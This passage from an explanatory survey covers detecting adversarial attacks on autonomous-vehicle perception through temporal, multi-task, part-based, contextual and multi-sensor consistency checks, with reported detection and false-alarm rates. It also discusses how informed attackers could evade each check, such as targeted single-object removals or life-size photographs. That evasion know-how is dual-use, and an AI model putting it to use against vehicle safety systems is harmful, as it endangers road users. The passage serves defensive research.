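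#### When earlier frames are wrong too

A language model can also detect contradictions over time. In a case study from *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), the driving software correctly identified a stop sign in three frames before an attack changed the label to a speed-limit sign, and the language model flagged the inconsistency. But like PhyScout, this check may not help if a sticker causes the wrong label from the first frame.

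An attack can produce errors that look like natural movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage whose effect changes with the viewing angle. As the angle changed, the object's estimated position shifted smoothly, which caused unnecessary braking. According to the study, checks over time and sensor fusion reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. AD² also compares successive frames, but it uses three cameras.

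### Do different tasks give matching answers?

Driving software may perform several tasks on one picture, such as finding objects, outlining them and estimating depth. An attack designed to disrupt one task may affect the others differently.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that compares the edges in the picture, the estimated depth map and the segmentation map, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "car" or "road". Where a car ends and the road begins, the colour, depth and type of object usually all change, so the edges should match. The detector flags the picture if at least two of the three pairs match too poorly.

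At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 71% of PGD attacks of eight grey levels on KITTI recordings and 100% on Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. At one grey level, it caught 6% on KITTI and 10% on Cityscapes. The network and detector together processed 20 pictures a second.

The detector also flagged 96% of KITTI pictures with random noise of eight grey levels, so an alarm may only mean that the picture quality is poor. Klingner and colleagues warn that the detector may miss changes to a small part of the picture.

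Attackers who knew about the detector were no better at evading it. At eight grey levels on KITTI, it caught 76% to 77% of attacks that also tried to keep the edges consistent, compared with 74% of those that ignored the detector. But the informed attacks also tried to damage both outputs as much as possible, which conflicts with keeping their edges consistent. An attacker who needs only one particular mistake might evade the detector more easily.

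### The August 2026 study: boxes and outlines

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Chen, Monteuuis and Petit of Qualcomm wanted a check that also works for local changes. They compare an object detector, which draws boxes, with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object separately. Two detections match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, which usually means that the shared area is at least half of the total area covered by the two boxes.

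The consistency score combines the share of each model's detections that match. If the models find N₁ and N₂ objects and M pairs match, it works out to

C = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

If the first model finds 10 objects and the second finds 8, with 8 matching pairs, the score is 16/18, or 0.89. If an attack makes the first model find 40 objects and the second find 10, with 5 matching pairs, the score falls to 10/50, or 0.2. The detector flags pictures that score below a threshold.

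#### Which models work best together?

The study tested all 30 pairs of six object detectors and five segmentation models on 1,000 driving pictures. The PGD attack targeted one model at a time with changes of up to 16 grey levels, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. It cut one detector's mean average precision from 0.302 to 0.002.

Every pair had an AUROC above 85%, most were above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. AUROC rose with the strength of the attack, so these figures are for a favourable case. Chen and colleagues report no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, which makes it hard to judge how the detector would perform in a car.

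The best pairs of models had similar designs. An attack on one model often transferred to the other but caused different mistakes, so their outputs rarely matched. Pairs with different designs agreed less than similar pairs on natural pictures, and more of their detections still matched under attack.

This advice may not hold for a more precise attack. The test attacks caused as much damage as possible, often creating many false objects. An attack that removes one pedestrian might transfer to a similar model and remove the same pedestrian there, leaving no disagreement between the two models.

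The score can also miss a small attack on only one model. Suppose both models find the same 20 objects, and an attack then hides one pedestrian from the object detector. The other 19 objects still match, so the score is 38/39, or 0.97. That is higher than the average of 0.91 for one of the tested pairs of models on natural pictures.

#### Attacks on both models

Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that target both models at once. For the pair of models that averaged 0.91 on natural pictures, a joint attack raised the score from 0.10 or lower to 0.34. An informed attack, which also rewarded similar outputs, raised it to 0.52. The detector still had an AUROC of 95% against the informed attack at the setting that put the most weight on consistency.

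The informed attack left both models almost useless, with average precisions of 0.012 and 0.027. An attacker who wanted the model to get only one object wrong could do far less damage and might achieve a much more natural score.

#### Speed and a road test

The two models and the consistency check together processed 20 pictures a second, while RobustDet, an object detector hardened against attacks, processed 11 on the same hardware. The check detected 99.9% of the attacks in that comparison, while RobustDet gave acceptable output for only 19%. But RobustDet had the harder task, because it had to find the right objects rather than just detect an attack.

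In a small road test, a car approached a printed stop sign designed to fool the object detector. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still recognised the sign, and the system logged an alert. The attack targeted only the detector, so the test didn't cover an attacker who knew about both models.

### Matching each object to its parts

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks each object separately instead of averaging over the whole picture. A pose estimator finds body parts such as heads and limbs, or vehicle parts such as wheels and bumpers. Every box must match exactly one set of parts of the right kind, and any box or set left over triggers an alarm. A second network checks whether the parts move naturally over time.

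VOGUES can catch attacks that shift a pedestrian's box to the side of the road or remove it, because the pedestrian's body parts are still visible in the original place. It caught at least 99.49% of digital attacks by people who didn't know about the defense and about 94% of physical ones. Its false-alarm rate was 1.78% on driving recordings and 2.98% on surveillance pictures. It processed 23 frames a second on a laptop.

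### Does the object fit the scene?

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) checks whether an object fits with the other objects and the background. A sink on a motorway, for example, is suspicious even if it looks exactly like a sink. The method trains a separate autoencoder for each class of object. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It tends to reconstruct an object badly when the setting is unusual, and the detector flags objects that are reconstructed badly. The detector's AUROC was above 95% in most tests on two standard photo collections.

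Muller and colleagues compared this method with three others on attacks that made driving software label stop signs as pedestrians. One of the four, KEMLP, uses rules based on human knowledge, for example that a stop sign must be octagonal.

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Movement (PercepGuard) | 99.0% | 5.0% |
| Parts (VOGUES) | 98.5% | 1.8% |
| Rules about objects (KEMLP) | 93.8% | 0% |
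| Context (Li and colleagues) | 81.7% | 8.3% |

This attack is relatively easy to catch because a stop sign has no limbs and doesn't move like a pedestrian. A stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign would be a better test of the movement, parts and context checks. VOGUES was also the only one of the four to catch attacks that moved or removed boxes in the tracking software.

Context checks work less well when a scene contains few clues, as on an empty road at night. They can also flag real but unusual events, such as a sofa falling off a lorry.

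### Everything passes through one lens

These checks share a weakness because all their evidence comes from the same camera. If someone puts a life-size photograph of a pedestrian at the roadside, the object detector finds a person, the segmentation model finds a human outline, and the pose estimator finds a head and limbs. The figure's stillness and location are also plausible for a real pedestrian. Muller and colleagues exclude false objects from what VOGUES can detect, because such objects can look real to people too. Estimating depth from the same picture may not help, since the estimate relies on the same misleading appearance.

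Interference with the sensor affects every later step. For example, if sound disturbs the image stabiliser, every task receives a blurred picture. The outputs may then disagree enough to trigger an alarm, but the car has no other view of the road to use instead.

Tramèr's theorem still applies when the system classifies an input, because tasks that share the same pixels act as a single detector. More tasks can make it harder for an attacker to find a working attack, but unlike a second sensor, they don't add information that the attacker can't alter.

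### How much harder is the attack?

Defenders reply that an attacker must now satisfy several conditions at once. For example, to pass PercepGuard, a pattern on a car must make the detector label the car a "person" and draw a bounding box that changes shape and position as a person's would.

In tests, this helped most when the attacker could alter only a small area. With the 60-by-60-pixel patch, 12.6% of informed attempts both fooled the object detector and passed PercepGuard. Man and colleagues estimate that a display this large at 5 metres would cost about $40,000. A printed poster would be much cheaper, but it couldn't change from frame to frame.

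Digital attacks with no limit on their size could always get past VOGUES, but they had to change pixels by an average of 127 of the 255 grey levels. Muller and colleagues describe informed attacks as 49.9% stronger than ordinary ones, but 127 is about 49.9% of 255, so the figure probably measures the size of the change rather than the increase over ordinary attacks. They say in their abstract that the changes have to be 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on tracking software. In physical tests with a small projector, VOGUES caught every informed attack that fooled the driving software.

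Context checks did much worse. In tests on ordinary photographs, the informed attacks in *ADC* (2021) typically fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and passed the context checks more than 80% of the time. Context may be easier to imitate than movement or body parts. But the difference may partly reflect how hard the attackers tried, because *ADC* set out to defeat such checks, while the designers of the other methods tested their own.

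### One camera compared with several sensors

Comparing sensors catches different attacks than most single-camera checks do, because it shows whether the sensors' data agree about the scene, while those checks test how software interprets one sensor's data.

| Check | Extra hardware | Attacks it can catch | Attacks it can miss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, over time | None | A car labelled as a person | A sign labelled as another sign, or a hidden object | Recordings and 45 road attacks; designers tested informed attacks |
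| One camera, between tasks | None, but possibly another model | A sticker that fools only one task | A realistic false object, or the same error in every task | Recordings and small physical tests; designers tested informed attacks |
| One camera, context | None | An object that doesn't fit the scene | A false label that suits the scene | Photographs and recordings; informed attacks usually passed |
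| Several cameras | At least one camera | A change to one camera's picture, or a flat projection | A sticker that every camera captures | Mostly simulated attacks; few informed tests |
| Camera with LiDAR or radar | A LiDAR or radar | An object that only one sensor detects | A sticker on a real sign, or an object that both detectors miss | Mostly altered recordings; few informed tests |

A system can also combine the two approaches by taking the label from a camera and the movement from another sensor. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) does this to protect ports from uncrewed attack boats disguised as ordinary vessels. Reifschneider points out that PercepGuard measures movement with the same camera the attacker may have fooled. His method uses radar to check whether a boat moves like the type of vessel the camera reports.

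The tests used ships' position reports in place of radar and simulated the attacks. When boats labelled as recreational headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots, a check of how quickly they were approaching the target flagged 94% to 95% of them, while a check of speed alone flagged 12%. With both checks, the system wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats.

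An informed attacker can still pass by staying below both limits, but the boat would then have to approach slowly, taking at least 31 minutes to reach the target from 6 nautical miles away. Repainting the boat or altering the camera image would not shorten that time unless it made the camera report a type of vessel that normally approaches faster.
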